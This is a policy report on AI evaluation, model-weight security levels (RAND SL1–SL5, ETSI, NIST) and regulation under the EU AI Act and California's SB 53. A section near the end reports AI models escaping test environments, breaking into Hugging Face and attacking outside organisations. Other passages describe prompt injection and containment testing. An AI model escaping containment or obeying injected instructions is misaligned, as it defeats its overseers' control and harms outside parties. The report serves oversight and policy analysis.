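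GAO could answer the questions about versions, attempts and the testers' skill by reporting more detail, but adding the missing comparison group would require a different experiment. GAO has good reason not to publish its prompts or the chatbots' answers, but it could safely publish how many prompts and accounts each test took.

### Whether to set standards now

CAISI has written that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", and that it is even less clear whether the measurements are valid. When NIST outlined a possible testing standard in 2025, it asked readers to point out anything "not ready for standardization". AI tests also become outdated quickly, so a compulsory test could soon be obsolete.

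In August, NIST published a draft four-stage procedure to help organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). This suits a hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot works for its patients. But regulators will find results harder to compare if every organisation builds its own test.

Developers can also train on a fixed public test, even unintentionally, because people post its questions and answers online and developers collect them when gathering training data. DeepSeek V4's weaker scores on private tests are consistent with training on public ones but do not prove it, because the private tests also covered different skills and DeepSeek V4 lagged on a public set of cybersecurity challenges too.

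One solution is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will begin with models that handle both images and text. AILuminate also keeps its official questions private and publishes a separate practice set. But outsiders cannot check hidden questions for errors, so they have to trust whoever holds them.

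Supporters of early standards can reply, much as Khan and Hadfield-Menell do, that reporting rules do not have to wait for agreement on the tests. Food labels list sugar and salt even though nutritionists still argue about the ideal diet. Similarly, the model version, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards will matter whichever benchmark people prefer next year. I find no equivalent reason to delay rules for reporting these details.

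 The cost is small for a large developer, though the network leaves open which items a small evaluator with little money should put first.

A developer can follow reporting rules for every test it publishes and still leave out tests with unfavorable results. Evaluators can largely prevent this by committing to a list of tests before they see any results, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4. The network includes this among its best practices. A regulator could require every developer to provide a dated list of planned tests without deciding which tests are the right ones.

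## Security levels for AI models and systems

People use "AI security" to mean two jobs. The first is preventing theft of a model's weights, since a thief can run a copy without the model's safeguards, however well those safeguards performed in tests. The second is protecting an AI system in use from attackers who try to manipulate it, for instance by hiding instructions in an email that it will read. The research institute RAND has proposed five security levels for the first job. A European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, mainly covers the second.

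### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole such a model could run it for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts and worked from the attackers to the defences.

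1. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and ability.
2. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins.
3. Experts helped them rate how feasible each attack was for each group, from 1 to 5.
4. They generally placed each defence at the lowest level where attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it stops.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Representative measures |
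|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
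| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

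The hardware limit at SL4 serves the same purpose as the data limit in Anthropic's ASL-3 controls. A thief could copy two terabytes of model weights in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need about 231 days at 100 kilobytes per second. Some of RAND's experts thought the hardware limit would hardly affect legitimate use, while others called it ineffective and very disruptive.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Developers sell access to their models over the internet, and RAND thought that nobody could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Developers would need new hardware for running isolated models, and probably help from national security agencies.

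The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Work on level 5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, published the first draft of its standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

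The draft puts the developer's work on a network with no outside connection. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that use the weights directly, and each enclave must fit in a single facility. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft of the weights even if other defences fail. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted disks or similar media, so training one model across several sites may be infeasible.

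A company that sells a chatbot could hardly work this way, but the draft is mainly meant for a developer whose AI is close to automating AI research and who therefore earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access. For running trained models, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities with "data diodes", which let data pass in only one direction.

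Current chips do not meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

Staff are a harder problem, because a company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that it could not, since only governments can provide the necessary counterintelligence support and secure sites. In an essay for the think tank IFP, researchers who helped define the original levels call for a national effort to reach SL5.

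Even perfect protection of a model's weights would leave the developer's methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five separate security levels for this know-how. An employee could pass on some of it in a brief conversation, which a limit on outgoing data would do little to prevent.

### Who uses the levels

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, lists the 2024 report among several documents that informed the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It also notes that leading developers still differ in their thresholds and planned controls. The security chapter of the EU's code of practice similarly asks providers to specify the attackers they want to stop. The RAND levels appear to have no legal force so far, and RAND described its lists of measures as "neither a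 complete standard nor a compliance regime".

The similar labels SL3 and ASL-3 can mislead. SL3 requires protection against insiders, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

Outsiders also know little about which security levels developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that these levels were not publicly stated anywhere and could only estimate them.

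### Checking a claimed level

RAND defines each security level by the attackers a system can resist, and lists the measures it estimates are the minimum needed to resist them. A company could implement every measure listed for SL3 and still have its model weights stolen because someone left an extra copy on a poorly protected server. Another company might achieve similar protection by different means. An assessor can therefore use the list to find serious gaps, but not to confirm that a company has reached the level.

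A clean record is weak evidence too, because most advanced attackers go undetected for years. The definitions are also open to interpretation. SL4 means that a system "can likely thwart most" standard operations by leading states, but RAND gives no percentage. If a system stopped 90% of such operations and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one theft.

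RAND's main practical answer is red-teaming of the company's own defences, which gets more demanding with each level:

- At SL2, outsiders review the company's security, and the company rewards people who report flaws.
- At SL3, an elite outside team with substantial funding sees the system's design and code, and also tests what an insider could do.
- At SL4, testers try to steal the weights by hand and with automated tools, and the team includes people with experience of intelligence agencies.
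- At SL5, the company also searches for flaws that nobody else has found.

Trying to break into a system can reveal flaws but cannot prove that the system is secure, because a different team, or one with more time and money, might still get in. No company is likely to hire a test team with the billion-dollar budget of the attacker in SL5's definition, so tests of SL5 will be weaker than the attacks it is meant to stop. Government testers could come closer to matching that attacker, and Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to them.

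Auditors can establish whether a company has the controls it claims. American experience suggests that companies should not be the only ones to check their own controls. Health care providers at first mostly assessed their own compliance with rules on patient data, and when the government began auditing a sample of them, it found widespread failures. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment.

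But outside checks can also fail. The payment card industry uses automated scanners to look for weaknesses, and Mitch and colleagues cite research in which some scanners missed known flaws. Companies with serious weaknesses received certificates as a result.

The SL5 draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve its facilities. This may work inside a company, but a regulator would have little reason to rely on the approval.

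An assessor also needs to know where the weights are used. RAND considered five settings: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and copies that run on another organisation's premises. A developer might protect its training systems to SL3 but a customer's copy only to SL2. Claiming SL3 for the model would be misleading, since a thief would target the customer's copy. The claim should specify the settings it covers, the date of the last test, and the testers' time, budget and access.

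### The European standard for AI systems

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets minimum security requirements for AI systems. It covers systems that include deep neural networks, such as chatbots, and is not designed for academic systems that nobody will deploy. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

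The standard divides responsibility between several roles, and one organisation can have more than one of them. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that summarises patients' records. The company that built it is the developer, and the hospital is the system operator. Whoever controls access to the records is a data custodian, and the doctors are end-users. Patients would presumably be "affected entities", although the standard confusingly defines these as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems.

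Thirteen principles follow the life of a system:

| Stage | Principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Train staff, design for security, assess threats, keep people responsible | Give the AI only the permissions it needs on other systems |
| Development | Track assets, secure the infrastructure and supply chain, keep records, test | Publish a policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities |
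| Deployment | Communicate with users | Tell users how the system will use and store their data |
| Maintenance | Provide updates, monitor behaviour | Log what users and the system do |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models properly | Securely delete data and configuration details |

Under each principle, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. For example, developers "shall" test a system's security before release but "should" use independent testers, so a developer can comply without independent testing.

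An auditor can easily check some requirements, such as whether a company has published a vulnerability policy. It is much harder to decide whether a developer has designed its system to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", because the standard does not specify which attacks or how many attempts. System operators may also consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose controls, so two hospitals could respond differently to the same threat and both comply.

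The standard covers RAND's subject only briefly. It requires developers to implement "proportionate protections" where model weights could be confidential, but does not specify which attackers those protections should stop.

EN 304 223 contains no test procedure and refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for ways to assess conformity. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that TS 104 216 was still in development when the standard came out.

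ETSI has done something similar for internet-connected household devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes a separate specification for testing devices against ETSI's baseline standard. Germany's federal cybersecurity office credits this specification with making test results comparable. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, Australia made requirements based on the baseline standard mandatory from March 2026.

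AI systems are likely to be harder to test in this way. A laboratory can check once whether a camera model comes with an easily guessed password, but a chatbot may behave differently after its next update, and attackers may have found new tricks by then. ETSI (2026) considers one-off audits insufficient for AI that keeps changing, so it published another specification, TS 104 008, for automated checks that continue while a system is in use.

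### NIST's overlays

NIST has a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which many high-security organisations use. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes planned overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST gave the project its current name in October 2026.

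Progress has been slow. As of 20 October 2026, the project's page listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI, in which NIST (2026) still asked readers about the structure and level of detail. For developers, NIST (2025) proposed, "resources pending", linking the catalogue to its guidance on secure software and on managing misuse.

A hospital choosing a chatbot today would get more from ETSI's standard than from NIST's overlays, because the standard is complete and divides duties between the hospital and its supplier. The overlays could eventually be more useful to auditors, since they would build on controls that many organisations already apply. NIST also intends them to cover specific components, including model weights, which ETSI's standard mentions only in general terms. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as an overlay on the same catalogue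 of controls, so a developer could use one set of controls for both overlays and see what SL5 adds.

### Four ways to enforce security

A security standard has little effect if developers can ignore it. Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in several American industries and set out four regulatory models for frontier AI.

| Model | Main tools | Experience in other industries | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
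| Standards enforced by government | Inspections, government break-in tests, fines, suspension | Chemical and nuclear plants: companies may spend too little on security when the public would bear most of the harm | Strongest protection, highest cost to developers |
| Authorisation for federal use | Outside assessment, loss of authorisation | Cloud services: contracts reward compliance, but delays led some agencies to use uncertified services | Moderate cost, but covers only developers that want government business |
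| Certification by an industry group | Outside audits, a public register, loss of certification | Payment cards: companies that depend on each other can set and enforce common rules | Practical rules, but weak pressure to join and a risk of leniency |
| Self-regulation with government help | Shared intelligence, help with testing and staff vetting | Health care and defence: companies that assess themselves often miss requirements | No new burden, but uneven security |

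The record of health care and defence counts against self-regulation, which Mitch and colleagues expect to improve security only in particular areas.

An industry scheme can later become legally binding. The American electricity industry had voluntary reliability standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. The industry's standards group asked for stronger powers, and Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005.

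Government rules can also become outdated or lapse. An independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. The legal authority for the whole chemical programme then expired in 2023.

Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to establish which kind of regime produces the best security. They recommend choosing one according to how dangerous AI might become and whether the market already gives developers enough reason to protect it. An industry group with outside auditors could plausibly check SL2, and perhaps SL3, but SL5 would probably require government involvement under any regime, because governments control the vetting and the most realistic testers.

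### Whether security is easier to standardise than behaviour

Basic security is easier to standardise than model behaviour. An auditor can check whether employees log in with hardware keys, whereas testing a chatbot's behaviour requires first deciding which answers are harmful. AI developers can also use established security controls and professional auditors, while evaluators of model behaviour are still working out how to report their tests.

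This advantage shrinks as attackers become more capable. RAND's experts disagreed much more about what states could do than about what ordinary hackers could do, partly because states keep their methods secret. RAND also did not test whether independent assessors would give the same company the same level, and they might well agree about SL1 but disagree about SL4.

The security of an AI system in use often depends on how its model behaves, for example on whether an agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email. Testing ETSI's requirement to withstand attacks therefore raises the same questions about versions, attempts and scoring as a jailbreak test. Older security standards offer little help with this. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to screen all outside data for malicious content, but acknowledge that even the best available methods do not stop sophisticated attackers.

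## European standards under the AI Act

A company gains special standing under the EU's AI Act by meeting a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Meeting ETSI's EN 304 223 does not give a company that standing. The Commission requested standards on AI in May 2023 and had cited one by late October 2026. Frontier models are instead covered by a code of practice, which has weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard.

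### From a legal duty to a presumption

The Act imposes heavy requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for recruitment, credit assessment and education. A company that puts such a system on the market, for example by selling software that ranks job applicants, is called its provider.

1. The Act states the duties in broad terms. The training data must be "sufficiently representative" and the accuracy "appropriate", but the Act gives no figure for either.
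2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to supply the detail.
3. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. National standards bodies and other interested groups comment on it during a stage called the Enquiry, and the national bodies then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished text and publishes its reference in the Official Journal.
5. The provider follows the standard. Regulators then presume that the software meets the duties the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

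The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A provider that follows a standard on data quality, for example, is not presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements. A regulator can still act if the software rejects qualified women, but must explain why following the standard was not enough.

Providers may prove compliance without following harmonised standards. However, most makers of hiring software assess their own conformity, and a harmonised standard gives them a method that regulators have already accepted. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, have a stronger incentive to use the standards, because they need an outside body to assess their systems unless they apply the standards in full. If the standards bodies fail to produce them, the Commission can write "common specifications" that have the same legal effect.

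### How the standards fell behind

CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline for the standards, April 2025, and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, so providers faced a law whose technical details did not yet exist.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the Enquiry on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

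On 19 November the Commission proposed to move the law's deadlines as well, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the Commission wanted to tie the start date to the standards. Stand-alone high-risk systems would have six months to comply after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and AI built into regulated products would have twelve. The duties would start by December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, even if the tools were not ready.

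Industry groups supported a delay but disagreed about its form. Two telecommunications associations asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, wanted fixed dates. The consumer organisation BEUC opposed the delay, and other campaigners doubted that the timetable needed to change. The Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, because it considered the amendments technical.

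Parliament and the Council of Ministers chose fixed dates. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported on 10 July that both had formally approved the omnibus. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Companies can plan around these dates, but the duties will start even if JTC 21 delivers the standards late again.

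Danish Standards also listed how far each standard had got by July. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved in a formal vote, awaiting publication |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | In consultation until 16 July |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In consultation until 30 July |
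| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation finished, comments under review before another vote |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

EN 18286 came out during the summer. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That was 18 months after the original deadline for the whole set of standards, and all the others were still in development.

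### What the quality management standard fixes

EN 18286 gives providers a way to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for developing and maintaining an AI system. The article lists what these must cover. For the provider of hiring software, some of the main items look like this:

| Subject | What the provider must have | What Article 17 leaves open |
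|---|---|---|
| Testing | Procedures for tests before, during and after development, and a stated frequency | Which tests to run and what score is good enough |
| Data | Procedures for collecting, labelling, storing and analysing data | How many applicants of each kind the data should include |
| Changes | A procedure for managing modifications to the system | How much retesting a small change needs |
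| Incidents | Procedures for monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents | How hard to look for problems that nobody has reported |
| Responsibility | A framework that sets out the duties of managers and staff | Who gets each job |

Two providers could therefore both have a sound quality management system but know very different amounts about their products. One might test its rankings every month on 50,000 past applications and compare results by sex, age and disability, while the other might test once a year on 500 applications and compare results only by sex. An auditor could confirm that each company had documented and followed its procedure. Other articles of the Act might require the second company to do more, but the standards for those articles are unfinished.

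The Act also lets providers adapt the system to their size. This is reasonable for a firm with six employees, but an auditor then has to judge what is proportionate.

*ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, an article on the German data protection site Dr. Datenschutz, discusses EN 18286 alongside ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI. A company may find the two similar to work with, but their legal effects differ. The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001, so a certificate for it creates no presumption of conformity.

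EN 18286 should reduce disputes about which procedures a provider needs. It will do much less to reduce disputes about test results, which depend more on the draft standards for bias, data quality and risk management. Nobody can measure either effect yet, because the duties the standard supports do not apply until December 2027.

### A code of practice for frontier models

General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, come under a different chapter of the Act. Its duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, harmful manipulation, damage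 to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents.

The Act allows harmonised standards for these models too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. One likely reason is that new models come out faster than standards can be produced. EN 18286 took more than three years from request to citation, while Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about half a year.

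Instead, independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only providers of models with systemic risk need the third chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises its duties, which include the following:

- Before release, the provider writes a safety and security framework. It explains when the provider will test a model, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and who is responsible. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives an unredacted copy within five business days.
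- The provider sets quantifiable risk tiers, including at least one that its models have not reached. It adds a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation.
- If a risk is unacceptable, the provider restricts the model, withdraws it or strengthens its safeguards, and then assesses it again.
- The provider sends the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it.
- Independent evaluators get free access to the most advanced versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available.
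- The provider reports serious incidents quickly, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure.

The code of practice requires risk tiers but does not specify where to set them. OpenAI and Amazon, for example, could both comply while using different baselines for help with biological weapons. The AI Office would then receive two frameworks with the same headings but could not compare their conclusions directly.

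The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The Commission presents it as a comparable practical tool for compliance, but European Parliament Research points out that only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity. A provider can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission doesn't have to presume that it has complied.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code of practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show the AI Office that they comply by other adequate means. The AI Office may therefore have to compare a signatory's framework with documents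 that use entirely different terms.

Some of the code's terms also need explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, covers a single commitment, which requires providers to assign four kinds of responsibility: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets these duties based on their wording, context and purpose, and includes a detailed checklist for assigning them. The checklist should help both regulators and providers, but it appeared almost three months after enforcement had begun.

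### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August.

The Commission first used these powers later that month. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had sent requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Companies must answer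 such requests and risk a fine if they ignore a second one.

Virkkunen did not name the developers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. On 9 October the Commission convened its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

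The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open one in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of annual turnover.

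The code's safety chapter covers security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, so OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to address these subjects a year before the Commission asked about them. But the code did not settle how much evidence was enough. For example, the Commission asks whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A developer might answer with a network diagram and a record of failed escape attempts, while the AI Office might expect an outside team to have attacked the environment for several weeks. To settle this in advance, the code would need to specify a test method for containment and a required result.

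The companies and the Commission may also disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act on these incidents. Bloomberg's sources said they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Each position has some support in the text. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", and the break-in affected a real company, Hugging Face. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental break-in. The exemption also covers only work done before a model goes on the market, so the answer may depend on whether this model was already on the market.

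The code calls for signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have made a promise that the Commission cannot enforce. A clearer code would not solve this, because the code cannot extend the Act's scope.

The European procedure compares well with the American one in June, when officials and Anthropic disagreed about what the government had asked for and what the company had refused. In the EU, the Commission sends a formal request, which the company is legally required to answer. If the case reaches court, the judges can read both documents. But the requests and replies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have narrowed the disagreement.

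### Who writes the standards and who can read them

JTC 21's draft on bias shows why critics object to technical committees deciding questions about rights. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer considers 60 of the men and 40 of the women qualified. The software shortlists 30 men and 20 women, all of them qualified. Men are more likely to be shortlisted overall (30% against 20%), but qualified men and women have the same 50% chance. A standard that compares overall selection rates would flag the software, while one that compares rates among qualified applicants would pass it.

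No calculation can decide which measure is fairer, particularly if the employer's idea of "qualified" already favours men. Hadfield and Clark's objection to leaving value judgements to private actors applies here. The system has real protections, since the Commission reviews each standard before citing it, providers may use other methods, and courts still enforce discrimination law. But most providers will probably follow whatever the standard recommends. JTC 21 could reduce the problem by requiring providers to report both figures and leaving the acceptable gap to legislators or courts.

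Participation is also uneven, as interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi. CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation, including small companies, academics and NGOs. JTC 21 also has a task group on inclusiveness, which runs workshops and surveys. This shows that many kinds of organisation take part, but not how much influence each has over the text. The drafting group of October 2025 was made up of people who were already active, which favours organisations that can pay someone to attend regularly.

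In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are made. Published records of who proposed each change and who paid for that person's time would let outsiders check the claim of broad participation.

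Finishing the standards sooner also has drawbacks. CEN and CENELEC stress that the October measures are temporary and that every draft still goes through an Enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. But if they skip the formal vote, a valid objection won't be addressed until the next version, and in the meantime providers can gain a presumption of conformity from the flawed one. They did hold a formal vote on EN 18286. Delay has drawbacks too, since people who apply for jobs or loans will wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protections against high-risk systems.

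A standard is a poor common reference if people cannot read it. Standards bodies normally sell their standards and argue that the income pays for the drafting. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged the Commission's refusal to give them four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in their favour. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the reasons for refusing access.

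The court did not abolish copyright in standards or order standards bodies to publish them online for free. The case concerned standards that the Commission had already cited, so the ruling gives no clear right to read drafts. A job applicant who wants to know how EN 18286 affects hiring software can rely on the ruling when asking the Commission for the text. The applicant has a weaker claim to the draft standard on bias, even though comments can still change it.

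## California's SB 53 and federal testing in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use any existing standards. The federal government tests advanced models for hacking ability but has not released the testing framework.

### Whom SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This total includes training after the original run, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold.

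Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A company can check its own training compute and revenue, so it can usually tell in advance whether the law will apply. But neither figure measures danger, and a more efficient training method could produce an equally dangerous model below the compute threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update these definitions.

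Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the security of unreleased model weights. The first subject listed is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

SB 53 does not name any standards or require developers to adopt one. Read literally, the law would allow a developer to write that it had reviewed the available standards and found none suitable, as long as this was true.

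SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Information from a model does not count if people can get much the same information publicly from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. Developers therefore cannot excuse their models' weapons advice by pointing out that other models give it too, whereas Anthropic's jailbreak scale leaves this question open.

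### Pointing to standards that hardly exist

A developer looking for standards to incorporate would find ISO/IEC 42001 for management, NIST's drafts on testing and industry papers, but very little that specifies how to measure a catastrophic risk or what result is acceptable.

Because SB 53 requires only a description, California didn't have to wait for standards to be finished. The EU tied its high-risk duties to more detailed standards and had to postpone those duties by sixteen months. But California's approach leaves most of the content to the developers, who choose their own thresholds and belong to the industry whose consensus the law requires them to consider.

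SB 53 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks, and they violate the law if they break those frameworks, even if they never lied about it. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only California's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

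Suppose one developer promises to keep full logs of every safety test and have an outside team repeat the most important ones, while another promises to "take account of emerging best practice where appropriate". If both lose their logs and skip the outside tests, the Attorney General has a clear case against the first developer but hardly any against the second, because nobody can show that the second broke its promise.

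The law may therefore encourage vague promises. The Attorney General could argue that publishing such a vague framework is itself a violation because it is not a "compliant document", but would then need a standard for how much detail is enough, which a published technical standard would provide. The fine is also small for these companies. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $15 million. Fines for several violations could add up to more than $1 million.

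The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to this design early on. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI argued that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. It also warned that SB 53 had no good way of keeping up to date, since the state's annual review leads only to recommendations.

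### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, defends SB 53's basic approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

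The report finds that much still depends on how California implements the law. The state must decide which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through information about incidents. It also needs more people and organisations capable of evaluating models, and fuller reports of serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined interested parties. One co-author now works at Anthropic, another at the California office that receives incident reports, and one of the advisers at OpenAI.

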